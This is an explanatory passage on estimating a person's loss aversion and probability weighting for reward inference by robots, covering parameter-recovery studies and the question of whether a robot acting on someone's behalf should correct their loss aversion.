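A robot with the right model of a person's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from someone without the bias. Suppose a robot knows that a prize is worth either 150 or 300 dollars to someone, and watches whether the person accepts an even chance of winning the prize or losing 100 dollars. A person who maximizes expected reward accepts in both cases, so the robot learns nothing. A person with the 1992 median parameters accepts only if the prize is worth at least about 274 dollars, so the robot can tell from the decision which value is right. If the possible values were 60 and 150 dollars, the loss-averse person would decline in both cases, and the robot could learn the value only from the person who maximizes expected reward.

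In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measure this with mutual information, the average amount by which observing the behavior reduces uncertainty about the reward. They simulated drivers merging into another lane and gave each driver one of four preferences for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preference, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about it. Among those who planned only three steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed overtook by leaving the road. Observing the three-step planners removed half of the uncertainty about their preference.

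Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias in small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. Given enough data, every bias except the one modeled on prospect theory made the demonstrator more informative than an optimal one at some strength of the bias. Their version of prospect theory only replaces each gain r with log(1 + r) and each loss with −c log(1 + |r|), where c is the loss aversion, and then averages these values using the true probabilities. This demonstrator is an ordinary maximizer with a different reward function, so the result doesn't show how informative someone with distorted probabilities would be.

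Data interpreted with the wrong model can be worse than no data. Suppose a robot initially believes the prize is equally likely to be worth 60, 150 or 300 dollars. The true value is 150, and the loss-averse person declines the bet. If the robot assumes the person noisily maximizes expected reward, with η at 0.05 per dollar, it lowers the probability of the true value from 33 to 23 percent. Five refusals lower it to 0.3 percent. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that assuming noisy rationality could leave the robot with worse beliefs than it started with.

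Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than ignoring the bias. In the example, a robot that assumed a λ of 1.5 instead of 2.25 would still expect the person to refuse any prize below about 173 dollars, so the refusals wouldn't mislead it about the 150-dollar prize.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate the model of the demonstrator has to be. They prove that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inferred reward, but their example changes the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions, they show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They also collected demonstrations from ten people steering a simulated lunar lander. The error in the inferred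 reward fell as the assumed model moved closer to the policy learned from these people.

Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't automatically extend to CPT because it requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the reward parameters change. Diminishing sensitivity can make it curve upward, for instance when a demonstrator rarely chooses an option with a large certain loss. They also assume that the data identify the reward uniquely, which is in doubt when the analyst has to learn the CPT parameters too.

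### Should a robot correct a person's loss aversion?

A robot that only predicts its partner's behavior should keep every parameter that improves the prediction. A robot that acts on a person's behalf must also decide whether the fitted λ describes what the person wants or a mistake in pursuing it. Suppose the robot can accept an even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100 for someone with the 1992 median parameters. It declines if it uses all of these parameters, but if it removes loss aversion and probability weighting and keeps the exponents, it accepts, as it would for any prize above 100 dollars.

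Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, calls this kind of correction "CPT debiasing". Its supporters argue that the value function without λ measures how much people care about outcomes, while λ and the weighting curves distort their choices. Some studies support part of this argument. They found that value functions estimated with prospect theory agree with people's direct judgments of how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. But one of the studies Thoma cites used only gambles between two gains, so it could not test loss aversion.

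The case for correction is strongest when the person's caution depends on how the decision is presented. Someone who turns down the bet 100 times gives up 2,500 dollars on average. If they accepted all 100 bets, they would have less than a 2 percent chance of losing money overall, and with the same CPT parameters they would gladly accept the whole series if it were offered as a single gamble. The robot could therefore accept the bets and still follow the person's own evaluation of the total.

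Thoma argues against correction even if expected utility is the right standard of rationality and CPT describes people accurately. A person may really care more about losses than gains, and would then make the same choices as someone who is merely misled by how the options are described. The robot cannot distinguish these two cases by collecting more choice data.

People can also reasonably pursue a goal under risk in more than one way. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. This preference is a little cautious but hardly irrational, and a robot that took the gamble for him would impose its own attitude to risk. If a person's choices are inconsistent, Thoma prefers the expected-utility model that fits them most closely, since it changes as little as possible. For the single bet, such a model could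 keep the person's threshold of 274 dollars by assigning more harm to losing 100 dollars.

The robot has another reason to be cautious, which is that the fitted model may be wrong. If a person's apparent loss aversion is really a sensible fear of bankruptcy, a robot that removes the loss-aversion parameter λ will take gambles that the person can't afford to lose.

Sometimes the robot doesn't have to decide whether loss aversion is a mistake or a real preference. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2023) treat that choice as an explicit value judgment and check which conclusions depend on it. Many German workers retire exactly at the official "normal" age, which they seem to use as a reference point. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age by one year makes people better off on either view. If loss aversion is a mistake, the change counteracts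 retiring too early. If it is a real preference, the change lowers the standard against which people compare their years of leisure, so they feel less of a loss. A large subsidy for working past that age, however, is a good idea if loss aversion is a mistake but can do harm if it is a preference. The published version (Reck and Seibold, 2026) also finds positive effects for local increases in the age and ambiguous ones for financial incentives.

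A robot could make the same check before it acts, by computing the best action with and without λ. If the two agree, it can go ahead. Otherwise, it should describe the decision to the person in more than one way, for example as a single bet and as part of a series, and ask which choice they want. If it can't ask, respecting the fitted loss aversion is the better default, at least when a loss would be hard to reverse, because the robot may have misread the person's caution.

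## How much data does one person's estimate need?

A person's loss aversion (λ) must be measured before a robot can respect or correct it. Laboratory gambles offer the best conditions for this because the payoffs are known amounts of money, the screen displays the probabilities, and each choice takes one step. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) lacks most of these advantages, so it will usually need more data to reach the same accuracy.

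### Coin tosses that people accept or reject

Psychologists often estimate λ by offering someone a series of even chances to win one amount or lose another. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, list 15 studies of this kind, with between 36 and 512 choices per person. They checked the method with a parameter-recovery test, using about the simplest version of prospect theory possible. Both exponents are 1, and gains and losses have the same decision weight, so

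log-odds of accepting = b + k (G − λL).

G is the prize, L is the possible loss, and k is the choice precision (η) multiplied by the decision weight of one half. The bias b is a readiness to accept gambles, whatever the amounts. Prospect theory usually has no such term, but when Walasek and Stewart removed it, the model fitted significantly worse for 15 to 48 percent of participants, depending on the experiment.

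One simulation used 100 gambles, with prizes and losses from 2 to 20 dollars. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30 percent of cases and above 2.62 in another 30 percent. In contrast, estimates of the overall share of gambles that a person would accept were almost perfect.

Estimation is difficult because the bias b and λ can compensate for each other. Suppose k is 0.2 per dollar for both Ann and Ben. Ann has a λ of 2.25 and no bias, while Ben has a λ of 1.8 and a bias of −0.55. Ann is then indifferent when the prize is 2.25 times the loss, and Ben when it is 1.8 times the loss plus $2.75.

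| Prize | Possible loss | Ann accepts | Ben accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 57% | 48% |
| 20 | 2 | 96% | 94% |
| 12 | 6 | 43% | 42% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% | 64% |
| 10 | 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 12 | 20% | 30% |

Ann's and Ben's probabilities of accepting differ by at most 10 percentage points on any of the 100 gambles. Ann accepts 22 gambles on average and Ben 23. Ann's 100 choices will typically be only 1.7 times as probable under her own parameters as under Ben's. An analyst who wants odds of 20 to 1 would need more than 500 choices.

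Walasek and Stewart conclude that even thousands of choices are not enough to estimate λ reliably. This is fair for strongly loss-averse people, but too strong for people who are mildly loss-averse and choose consistently. Their other simulation copied the median participant of an earlier experiment, who had a λ of 1.26. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 choices and 0.07 after 640, so the error shrank with the square root of the number of choices. An error that small would be acceptable for many purposes. For a λ of 2.25, however, the spread in the 100-gamble simulation corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.6. Reducing it to 0.1 at the same rate would take about 3,600 choices.

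Errors of this size matter most when comparing individuals. Walasek and Stewart simulated brain-imaging studies with 15 to 35 participants, in which the true λ correlated at 0.65 with a brain response. With the estimated λ, the correlation ranged from −0.73 to 0.77, with a median of 0.10. A robot that used an estimated λ to sort its users into cautious and bold would have the same problem.

Group averages are more accurate than individual estimates. In the simulation with 64 choices, the average over 50 people had a standard error of only 0.02. But averaging over more people doesn't remove a bias that their estimates share. Broomell, Sloman and He (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies*, studied a model with a curved value function, in which noisy choices bias the estimated exponent. When the true exponent was 0.30, the average estimate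 was 0.30 at a choice precision of 1.0, but 0.59 when choices were noisier, at a precision of 0.2.

### What can other people's choices add?

Estimating the exponents as well introduces another trade-off. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, found that λ was hard to recover because the loss exponent β has a similar effect. With the 1992 medians, for example, a loss of 20 dollars has a value of −31.4. It has nearly the same value if λ is 1 and β is 1.15. A loss of 10 dollars would distinguish the two parameter sets, with values of −17.1 and −14.1 respectively, but only if the person chooses consistently enough for the difference to show. A model of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) can therefore produce loss aversion even when λ, the loss-aversion parameter, is 1. To avoid this, Nilsson and colleagues set β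 equal to α, which also stops λ from depending on the unit of money.

Like Baillon and colleagues, they estimated everyone's parameters together. Suppose λ averages 2 in a group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate from one member's choices alone is 3, with a standard error of 0.6. If the analyst weights the two by their precision, the member's estimate becomes 2.4 and its standard error falls to 0.38. The improvement comes from the other members' data, so the method can't help a robot that has observed only one person.

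Murphy and ten Brincke, in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, used data from the group to choose between sets of parameters that fit one person about equally well. If Ann's parameters are common and Ben's are rare, the method attributes ambiguous choices to someone like Ann. They report significantly more reliable individual estimates than with other common methods. Reliable estimates can still be inaccurate. A method that assigned the group average to everyone would be perfectly reliable, but it would reveal nothing about individual differences and would give someone like Ben the wrong λ every time.

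Predicting the same people's later choices is a more demanding test. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, analyzed 142 people who made the same 91 choices between two gambles on two occasions. They fitted CPT hierarchically to the first session, then compared it with a model that adds a separate aversion to large losses. The larger model predicted the second session better, but only slightly on average. Its estimate of λ was also significantly lower, so even with two sessions and information pooled across people, the size of λ depended on what else the model included.

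Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, tested how much good prior information can help when the choices are uninformative. They took parameters fitted to the choices of 389 people, who had each accepted or rejected 64 coin tosses, and used them as the starting assumption (the prior) for simulated people. The three parameters to estimate were λ, η and a single exponent. They simulated 1,000 people in each of six combinations of gambles and populations, and fitted each person with three different priors.

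Overall, the estimates shared 30 percent of their variance with the true values for λ, 11 percent for the exponent and 2 percent for choice precision. In one condition, a prior that matched the simulated population raised the figure for λ to 74 percent, compared with 52 percent for a flat prior. With the matching prior, the figure for choice precision was still only 7 percent. Spektor and Kellen conclude that better priors cannot reliably make up for an uninformative experiment. Their results support this more clearly for choice precision than for λ.

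They also report that, with the matching prior, the 95 percent intervals contained the true λ only 66 percent of the time. This is hard to attribute to weak data, which only make correctly computed intervals wider. If simulated people come from the prior itself, such intervals must contain the truth 95 percent of the time on average. The shortfall suggests a numerical problem in the fitting, which may have worsened some of the other results. With a prior from the wrong group, the intervals contained the true λ only 31 percent of the time.

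### Which choices are informative?

In the coin-toss model, a choice that the person accepts with probability P contributes

P (1 − P) × (kL)²

units of information about λ. If the other parameters are known, the standard error of λ is one divided by the square root of the total. With k at 0.2 and a possible loss of 10 dollars, a choice at the point of indifference contributes 1 unit. A gamble that the person accepts 99 percent of the time contributes 0.04, so it takes 25 such choices to equal one close call. Only gambles that mix gains and losses can separate λ from choice precision.

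When several parameters are unknown, the gambles also have to vary. When the possible loss is about 6 dollars, Ann and Ben need almost the same prize to be indifferent to the gamble, so no number of close choices at that loss would distinguish them. When the possible loss is 20 dollars, Ann needs a prize of 45 dollars and Ben needs about 39. If the prize is 42 dollars, Ann accepts 35 percent of the time and Ben 66 percent. Sixteen choices like this would typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct person. Reaching the same odds with the original set of gambles, whose largest prize was 20 dollars, would take more than 500 choices.

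Probabilities need to vary too, because coin tosses reveal the weighting curve at only one point. A 35 percent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.34 if γ is 0.61 and 0.37 if γ is 0.8, so choices at that probability reveal little about γ. Choices at 90 percent are much more useful, because the weights there are 0.71 and 0.84.

The best gambles to use depend on the person. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, simulated 300 people who each made 200 choices between gambles for gains, with every parameter known except the exponent. Estimates were precise for people with an exponent of 0.8 and much less so for people with 0.2, whose choices hardly changed when the exponent did. They then picked the 200 gambles for which choices changed most as the exponent varied between 0.1 and 0.3. With these gambles, low exponents were easier to estimate,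 but 0.8 was slightly harder.

An experimenter could avoid this by choosing each gamble based on earlier answers. Walasek and Stewart advise against this for comparing people, because the set of gambles can change the estimates. In their earlier paper, *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), λ fell below 1 when the losses covered a wider range than the gains. André and de Langhe objected that λ did not change significantly when estimated only from the gambles that all groups had seen. A reply, *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, points out that the groups still differed greatly in how willing they were to accept those shared gambles, and attributes the lack of a significant difference in λ to the difficulty of recovering it accurately. For a robot that serves one person, comparability between people matters less, so adapting the questions is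 probably worth the risk.

A better design can improve an estimate as much as a longer experiment can. Spektor and Kellen simulated a learning task of 100 choices between two options, in which the estimated choice precision shared 52 percent of its variance with the true value. Doubling the number of choices raised this to 62 percent. Keeping 100 choices but also showing the payoff of the option not chosen raised it to 64 percent.

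### When the demonstrator never wavers

Passively observing a perfectly consistent person can leave λ almost undetermined. Suppose someone always accepts an even chance of winning 300 dollars or losing 100, and always declines an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. If the exponents are 1, gains and losses have equal weights and there is no bias, λ lies somewhere between 1.5 and 3. A thousand repetitions of the same two choices would not narrow that range. Sloman and colleagues compare a similar problem to guessing the temperature from whether it is snowing, since if it never snows, the temperature could be 40 degrees Fahrenheit or 100.

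A less consistent person's choices reveal more about λ. Someone who accepts the better bet 68 percent of the time and the worse one 32 percent must have a λ of 2.25, halfway between the two thresholds. After 100 choices, the standard error would be about 0.21. This inference is valid only if the analyst has the right choice rule.

The consistent person is much easier to measure if the analyst can choose the bets. The next bet would have a prize of 225 dollars, and each answer would halve the remaining range, so five answers would narrow λ to an interval of 0.05. But most people aren't this consistent. Kovalenko and colleagues cite experiments in which people reversed 20 to 30 percent of their choices when they faced them again. IRL also usually has to use whatever situations the demonstrator encountered, which may not include choices between nearly equal options, however consistent the demonstrator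 is.

Most of the studies of drivers and robot partners had fewer informative choices per person than these experiments. The roundabout study had 67 encounters across all its drivers, the maze study fitted its model to one route per person, and the tower study observed one choice per person. The study of physical contact with a robot comes closest to a laboratory design, with about 100 trials per person, but it never varied the reward or the force of the push. If 100 coin tosses with known payoffs leave a standard error of 0.6 for λ, we shouldn't interpret differences between individuals in these studies as differences in loss aversion or probability weighting.

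### Borrowing parameters from other studies

An analyst with little data can fix some parameters at typical values and estimate only the rest. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average exponent was 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which implies more curvature than the 0.88 estimated for the 1992 students. Average sensitivity to probabilities was 0.68, where 1 means people respond fully to changes in probability.

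These averages are precise, but a new study may differ considerably from them. Study characteristics, such as the type of task and the participants, explained 49.5 percent of the variation between studies in curvature, but only 21.5 percent of the variation in sensitivity to probabilities. The method of measurement was the most important predictor. Studies that use lists of choices, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their columns of sure sums, tend to find less curvature than studies that use separate choices between two gambles. Imai and colleagues warn that the method may not be the cause. Still, demonstrations resemble separate choices more than lists, so 0.67 is probably a better default than 0.88.

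The averages also roughly support Nilsson and colleagues' decision to make the exponents equal, but the remaining gap can bias the estimate of λ. If the true exponents are 0.67 and 0.71 and the analyst uses 0.67 for both, the estimated λ will be about 20 percent too high when the stakes are around 100 dollars.

The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is harder to take from earlier studies. Imai and colleagues leave it out because Brown and colleagues had covered it in a separate meta-analysis in 2024. In the accept-or-reject studies that Walasek and Stewart list, the reported averages range from 1.15 to 2.37. An analyst who uses a published λ also has to use the exponents it was estimated with. Suppose a person accepts a coin toss that could lose them 100 dollars only if they could win at least 200, and gives the chances of winning and losing equal weight. Their λ is 2 if the exponents are 1, but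 1.84 if they are 0.88 and 1.59 if they are 0.67. If an analyst took the λ of 2 from the model with exponents of 1 and used it with exponents of 0.67, they would predict that the person needs a prize of 281 dollars.

### Odds that people learn from experience

Imai and colleagues included only experiments that told participants the probabilities, but drivers usually have to learn from experience how often other cars yield. Imai and colleagues say that many studies in which people learn the probabilities by sampling find the opposite distortion, with too little weight on small chances and too much on large ones. They left these studies out because Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig had reviewed them in 2018.

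Limited experience may explain part of the difference. Someone who has faced a situation ten times has a 60 percent chance of never having seen an outcome with a 5 percent probability, and may reasonably act as if it were rarer. This would be a mistaken belief rather than probability weighting. Samples also seem to matter when people already know the odds. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider (2024) in which showing people samples from fully described gambles eliminated the usual insensitivity to probabilities.

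The γ estimated from the students in the 1992 study would make the model overweight small chances, but a driver who knows the junction from experience may underweight them. If there are too few demonstrations to estimate γ for an experienced driver, setting it to 1 is therefore safer than borrowing a value from described gambles.
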